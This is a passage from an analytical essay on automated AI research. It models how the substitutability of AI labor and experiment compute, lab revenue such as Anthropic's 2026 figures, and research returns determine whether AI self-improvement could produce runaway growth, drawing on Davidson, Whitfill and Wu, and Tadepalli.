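| 500 | 6 | 9 |
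| 800 | 9 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 21 | 9 |

With 2,000 chips serving customers, the gain in running models is worth more than twice as much as the gain in experiments. This is true even for a lab that cares only about research, because it can use the freed chips for experiments. If lower costs lead customers to use the models more, the lab frees fewer chips but earns more money, which it can use to buy more chips.

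More generally, if customers use at least as many chips as research does, and the lab can move chips freely, then running models 1% more efficiently frees at least as many chips as running experiments 1% more efficiently. This holds for any value of σ, so a large enough business can outweigh the price effect within research, however strong that effect is.

However, some improvements to automated AI researchers don't help customers. For example, better judgment about which pretraining experiment to run next is valuable inside the lab, but few customers would pay for it. Labs have a commercial incentive to make models cheaper to run and to improve skills that both they and their customers use, such as coding.

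### What Anthropic's 2026 figures imply

Anthropic's sales have grown enough for this pull to be strong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic spent 58% of that revenue, or about $9.8 billion, on compute, as Dina reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026). Sales have also grown relative to compute spending. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Anthropic earned about 70 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025 and about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The figure fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter.

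The split of the $9.8 billion compute bill between research and serving customers has to be inferred. One way is to use the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) considers margins between 40% and 80% for Anthropic. Press reports gave a margin of 40% for 2025, but the margin must now be higher if serving costs are all compute. At 40%, serving customers would have cost $10.2 billion, more than the whole compute bill.

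The next table shows two possible margins. It also assumes that 10% of research compute runs AI researchers, which is a guess.

| Gross margin | Serving customers | Research and training | Compute that cheaper running would affect | Compute that cheaper experiments would affect, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $6.8 billion | $3.0 billion | $7.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 80% | $3.4 billion | $6.4 billion | $4.0 billion | $5.8 billion |

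At a margin of 60%, a 1% efficiency gain in running models would save more than twice as much as a 1% efficiency gain in experiments. The savings are equal at a margin of about 74%, and at 80% the gain in experiments could save more. The last column includes final training runs, which don't always benefit from better experimental methods, so these figures somewhat understate the relative savings from making models cheaper to run.

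Better AI labor can also increase sales. In the third quarter, 1% more revenue would have added $170 million, compared with $98 million from a 1% saving on all compute, though serving the extra demand would have used up part of the $170 million. But Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A lab whose rivals are also cutting prices still has to improve its models, but customers get much of the benefit.

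### Why sales might not change the direction much

Research compute may still be a lab's largest cost. Epoch AI estimates that it made up 42% of Anthropic's total expenses in 2025. Making all experiments and training runs 1% cheaper would have saved $41 million that year, compared with $27 million for a 1% saving on serving customers. The comparison is similar in the 2026 estimates with a margin of 80%.

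Customers also pay for new models, which result from research as a whole. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were worse in practice than its competitors' models. If that is right, customers respond quickly to the quality of the latest model, and a lab that runs experiments more efficiently can earn more by improving its next model sooner.

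When customers will pay more for a better model, research becomes more valuable, but neither input is favored. If the higher price doubles the value of better research, it doubles the value of gains in both experiment efficiency and the efficiency of AI researchers. Demand changes the direction of research only where an improvement helps customers directly, for example by making the model cheaper to run.

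Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the core of its business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A lab with this plan has a commercial reason to ease whichever shortage limits its research, including a shortage of experiments. The incentive to amplify AI labor should be stronger at a company that earns most of its money by running existing models cheaply and in large volumes.

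## What the direction of research does to the pace of AI progress

If σ is below one and a lab with plentiful AI labor keeps amplifying that labor without ever improving its experiments, its research speed has a ceiling. In his 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson calculated that this ceiling would be about 6 times the 2025 speed if σ is 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) and about 32 times if σ is 0.83 (ρ = −0.2), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. The value of σ is disputed, and Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates lie on opposite sides of one.

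### How soon the ceiling matters

The table extends Davidson's calculation to limited amounts of AI labor. It shows research speed relative to its starting level, with experiment compute fixed and the two inputs weighted equally.

| AI labor relative to the start | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
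| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

The first tenfold increase in AI labor has a similar effect in all three columns. Davidson thinks that if ρ is between −0.2 and 0, a shortage of compute will make little difference until AI labor has grown by several orders of magnitude. That seems slightly too optimistic to me, because with 1,000 times as much AI labor, research at ρ = −0.2 is already only a third as fast as at ρ = 0.

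The ceilings also depend heavily on assuming equal weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from spending, the ceilings fall from about 6 and 32 to about 3 and 8.

The five lab researchers whom Forethought interviewed guessed that a 900-fold increase in labor would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. The formula with equal weights gives about 5 times at ρ = −0.4 and 10 times at ρ = −0.2. But the researchers also expected AI labor to get much more insight out of each unit of compute, for example through better experimental design and choice of projects. Their guesses probably include some of that gain, so the researchers would presumably expect less from labor alone.

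The ceiling cannot hold exactly in the extreme case. Davidson points out that an unlimited number of AI researchers could simulate any experiment by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This would be wholly impractical, but it means labor can in principle replace compute completely.

### Why better experiments raise the ceiling

The ceiling is proportional to $A_C C$, so making experiments ten times as efficient makes it ten times as high.

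Suppose ρ is −0.4 and AI labor has grown 1,000-fold, so that research is 4.9 times as fast as at the start. Making AI labor another ten times as efficient raises this to only 5.3 times. Making experiments ten times as efficient instead raises it to 39 times, because the lab then has enough experiments to use much more of its AI labor.

Davidson makes this point in reply to the argument that limited compute will stop AI systems from speeding up their own improvement. In that argument, experiment compute is a fixed input.

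The reply is weaker if researchers learn mainly from experiments close in size to the best models. Whitfill noted in an online discussion that the gains from better algorithms then cancel out, because better algorithms raise the standard for a near-frontier experiment just as much. He and Davidson thought a lab might get around this by training models of a fixed capability with less and less compute, which Davidson said would work "at least for a while". A lab racing its competitors might not want to do this.

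### One efficiency for both inputs

The discussion took place in the comments on an early version of Whitfill and Wu's paper, which asked when AI progress could run away. Runaway growth here means that progress keeps getting faster even though the lab has a fixed number of chips and people. Whitfill and Wu let better algorithms amplify only labor. With AI systems doing all the research, their equation is

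$$\dot A = A^{\varphi}\, F(C,\, A L)^{\lambda}$$

A is the quality of the algorithms, and $\dot A$ is how fast it rises. As before, a φ below one means that each percentage gain takes more research than the last. The exponent λ is at most one, and is below one if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

If σ is below one, F approaches its ceiling as A rises, and further progress depends only on $A^{\varphi}$. Growth can then run away only if φ is above one. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above one implausible, because even a fixed staff of human researchers would then produce runaway growth.

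Davidson replied that better algorithms let a lab run more experiments as well as more AI researchers. He proposed an equation in which A multiplies both inputs. He left out λ, but with it the equation is

$$\dot A = A^{\varphi}\, F(A C,\, A L)^{\lambda} = A^{\varphi+\lambda}\, F(C, L)^{\lambda}$$

The second step uses the fact that doubling both inputs doubles F. The two inputs now grow together, so neither becomes scarce relative to the other, and growth runs away whenever φ + λ is above one, whatever the value of σ.

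For example, suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 1. If algorithms improve only labor and the lab is near its ceiling, each doubling of A takes 41% longer than the last. If they improve both inputs, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last. In that case, if the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would take about 3.4 years, though in practice physical limits would stop the doublings before then.

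The condition φ + λ > 1 is easier to understand in terms of r, the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of all past research. In this model r = λ/(1 − φ), so as long as φ is below one, growth runs away when r is above one. Each doubling of research then produces more than one doubling of efficiency, which is more than enough to double research again.

### Two efficiencies that grow separately

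Another commenter doubted that better software would help experiments as much as it helps AI labor. Most compute for AI labor goes to running models, while most compute for experiments probably goes to training them. Davidson agreed that there was no particular reason to expect the same rate of progress and wrote separate equations for the two. In the notation used here, and with a common λ, they are

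$$\dot A_C = A_C^{\varphi_C}\, F(A_C C,\, A_L L)^{\lambda} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \dot A_L = A_L^{\varphi_L}\, F(A_C C,\, A_L L)^{\lambda}$$

Whitfill worked out when growth runs away. If σ is below one, research effort eventually depends on whichever efficiency grows more slowly. If that is experiment efficiency, F becomes proportional to $A_C$, and the first equation becomes $\dot A_C \propto A_C^{\varphi_C+\lambda}$. This runs away only if $\varphi_C + \lambda$ is above one, which is equivalent to the return to research on experiments, $r_C$, being above one. The return on the faster-growing side, $r_L$, must then be above one too. The same argument applies in reverse if AI labor is the slower side.

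If σ is above one, research effort eventually depends on the faster-growing efficiency. A return above one for either efficiency is then enough to cause runaway growth in that efficiency, and the resulting growth in research effort makes the other efficiency run away as well.

The table gives these conditions and applies them to a hypothetical lab with a return of 1.3 on research into AI labor and 0.8 on research into experiments. The middle row isn't in the comments, but it follows from the same equations.

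| σ | Growth runs away if | Does it in the example? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | both returns are above one | no |
| 1 | the average of the two returns, weighted by γ and 1 − γ, is above one | yes, just barely with equal weights (1.05) |
| Above 1 | either return is above one | yes |

Davidson noticed an exception to the first row. If $\varphi_L$ is above one, labor efficiency runs away even if experiments hardly improve. But Davidson calls this case unrealistic, for the same reason that Whitfill and Wu gave. The estimates Tadepalli collected also all imply values of φ well below one. Even if $\varphi_L$ were above one, the lack of experiments would limit research effort, so the lab would have extremely efficient AI researchers but too few experiments to keep them busy.

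Whitfill wrote that the result had changed his mind. If research on both sides has high enough returns, σ doesn't determine whether growth runs away. σ matters when the returns are high enough on one side only, which is a real possibility because the two kinds of efficiency may improve at very different rates.

The sharp change at σ = 1 is somewhat misleading, because the conditions describe what happens eventually. In the example, progress accelerates as long as the average of the two returns, weighted by each input's current share of the value of research, is above one. Suppose the shares start equal and the efficiencies grow in proportion to their returns. If σ is below one, experiments' share rises as AI labor's efficiency outgrows theirs, and the acceleration ends when that share reaches 60%. The table shows how much each efficiency has risen by then.

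| σ | Rise in labor efficiency | Rise in experiment efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 0.83 | 190-fold | 26-fold |
| 0.9 | 13,000-fold | 340-fold |

Even an acceleration that eventually stops could therefore transform AI research if σ is close to one. Whitfill also mentioned that σ might fall over time. Growth could then appear to be accelerating without limit until σ dropped below one, and slow down afterward.

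In the 2025 note, Davidson very tentatively estimated a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would increase at least 100,000-fold within a year without any new hardware. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips.

### Dividing research between the two

In the comments' equations, the same research improves both inputs at full strength. This is reasonable for a better architecture, but a lab has to aim much of its research at one input or the other. As an illustration that goes beyond the published discussion, suppose the lab devotes a share x of its research effort to experiments and the rest to AI labor:

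$$\dot A_C = A_C^{\varphi_C}\,(xF)^{\lambda} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \dot A_L = A_L^{\varphi_L}\,\big((1-x)F\big)^{\lambda}$$

A fixed x only multiplies each equation by a constant. With λ = 1 and an even split, everything takes twice as long as when research helps both inputs fully. The conditions for runaway growth stay the same, because they depend on the exponents. The exception is a lab that puts nothing into experiments, which is back under the fixed ceiling if σ is below one, however high the return on experiments would have been.

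The split can still greatly affect speed. The table shows how fast research effort would grow if AI labor had just increased a hundredfold and the lab could raise either efficiency by 10% a year by working only on that one.

| σ | All research on AI labor | Even split | All research on experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% a year | 5% a year | 9.9% a year |
| 0.9 | 3.7% a year | 5% a year | 6.3% a year |
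| 2 | 9.1% a year | 5% a year | 0.9% a year |

At σ = 0.5, a lab that amplified only AI labor would make almost no progress, although it would probably see its AI researchers improve every month. At σ = 0.9, even the worst choice of what to amplify gives more than half the growth of the best one.

If σ is below one, a lab that adjusts x will move research toward whichever of AI labor and experiments lags, because the lagging side has the larger share of the value. If the difficulty of finding improvements also rises faster for experiments than for AI labor, the lab has to put an ever larger share of its research into experiments to keep the two in balance. Adjusting the split makes progress faster than keeping it fixed, but it can't produce runaway growth if the return on experiments is below one, because experiments would improve too slowly even if they received all the lab's research. If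 σ is above one, the lab moves research toward the side that is already ahead.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem inside a single training process, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that part infinitely efficient would only double the efficiency of the whole. Some parts also have natural limits. Low-level code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less with new architectures. If they are right, early gains will mostly amplify AI labor, and an acceleration based on those gains could stall unless AI systems also learn to improve the parts that are progressing more slowly.

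### Two conditions for AI labor alone

Tadepalli estimates whether growth could run away when two things amplify AI labor: capability (the share of research tasks that AI systems can do) and efficiency (their output on those tasks per unit of compute). Research tasks are complements in his model, so both have to improve quickly for growth to run away.

If capability improves too little, the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research. With the elasticity of 0.61 between tasks used in Tadepalli's main calculations, AI systems that could do 90% of the tasks with unlimited efficiency would make research at most about 370 times as productive as the human researchers working alone. If efficiency improves too little, the lab has too little AI labor for the tasks that AI systems can do.

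Each part needs a return above one, as in the two-efficiency model. Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency by dividing the yearly growth in efficiency by the growth in research labor at AI companies. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and research labor about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07.

The return to capability takes more steps to estimate because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He counts only the 46% of this growth that he attributes to better software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI systems could not yet do. This gives a return of 3.45.

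| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Return to efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Growth runs away in 49% of the simulations, which draw their uncertain inputs at random. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of runaway growth. Efficiency is weaker than capability in 80% of the simulations. When only capability is improving fast enough, which happens in 37% of them, cheaper and better AI labor would make the difference. The speed of efficiency gains also accounts for more of the uncertainty than anything else. Growth runs away in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency gains, and in none of those in the fifth with the slowest.

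These results don't show whether labs should amplify AI labor or save compute. The compute in the model only runs AI researchers. The model leaves out experiment compute, which Tadepalli describes as potentially one of the biggest obstacles to runaway growth. The elasticity of 0.61 is between one research task and another, so it isn't an estimate of σ between AI labor and experiment compute, though both are below one. When Tadepalli finds that efficiency is the bottleneck, he means that it lags behind capability, and both belong to the labor side of the two-efficiency model.

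### The missing condition for experiments

If σ between AI labor and experiment compute is below one, runaway growth also requires a return above one on research into experiments. Tadepalli's figure of 49% of simulations would then be too high. For example, if the condition for experiments held in half of the simulations, independently of the other conditions, growth would run away in only about a quarter. The share would fall less if the same discoveries improved both AI labor and experiments. If σ is above one, the true share could be higher than 49%, because fast progress on experiments alone might be enough.

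Nobody has published an estimate of the return on experiments. Dividing possible measures of experiment efficiency by Tadepalli's figure for research labor shows roughly how uncertain that return is.

| Measure of experiment efficiency | Gain per year | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Training gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Patel and Han's small models, data and recipes combined, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 0.7 |
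| Pretraining to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| TasteVal's compute multiplier, since December 2025 | 16-fold | 3.2 |

The figures cover different periods, and the last one is probably too high, since some of the gain may be substitution and labs now use much more AI labor than their staff numbers reflect. Still, the table includes values on both sides of one. The first two measures, which are closest to the small experiments that labs run most often, are below one. TasteVal, the only one that directly measures how well a researcher uses experiments, is far above one.

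Tadepalli's estimates for AI labor may also be biased because he leaves out experiment compute and attributes past progress entirely to growth in research staff. Cunningham and colleagues measure research effort as an average of all its inputs, weighted by spending, and they cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year. If experiment compute grew at that rate and accounts for two thirds of research effort, effort has grown about 3-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. The return to efficiency then falls from 1.07 to 0.85, below the threshold of one, and the returns in the last table would also be about a fifth lower. The size of this correction is uncertain, but the central estimate is so close to one that even a small correction could move it below the threshold.

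Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that the feedback would be strong enough for growth to sustain itself if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and it has been rising. A shortage of experiments could lower it again, because better AI researchers would then add less to research.

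### When the lab can buy more chips

All these ceilings and conditions assume a fixed number of chips. If experiment compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the ceiling on research speed would rise at the same rate even if experiments never became more efficient. After two years it would be about 11 times as high. A fixed ceiling therefore matters most for an acceleration that takes months rather than years.

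Better AI can also help pay for the chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which discoveries in one field of research help others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

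In such an economy, a low return on experiment efficiency doesn't necessarily determine the pace of progress, because a lab can also run more experiments by buying chips. But factories and power plants take time to build, and until the new chips arrive, a lab with σ below one can raise its ceiling only by getting more from each experiment.
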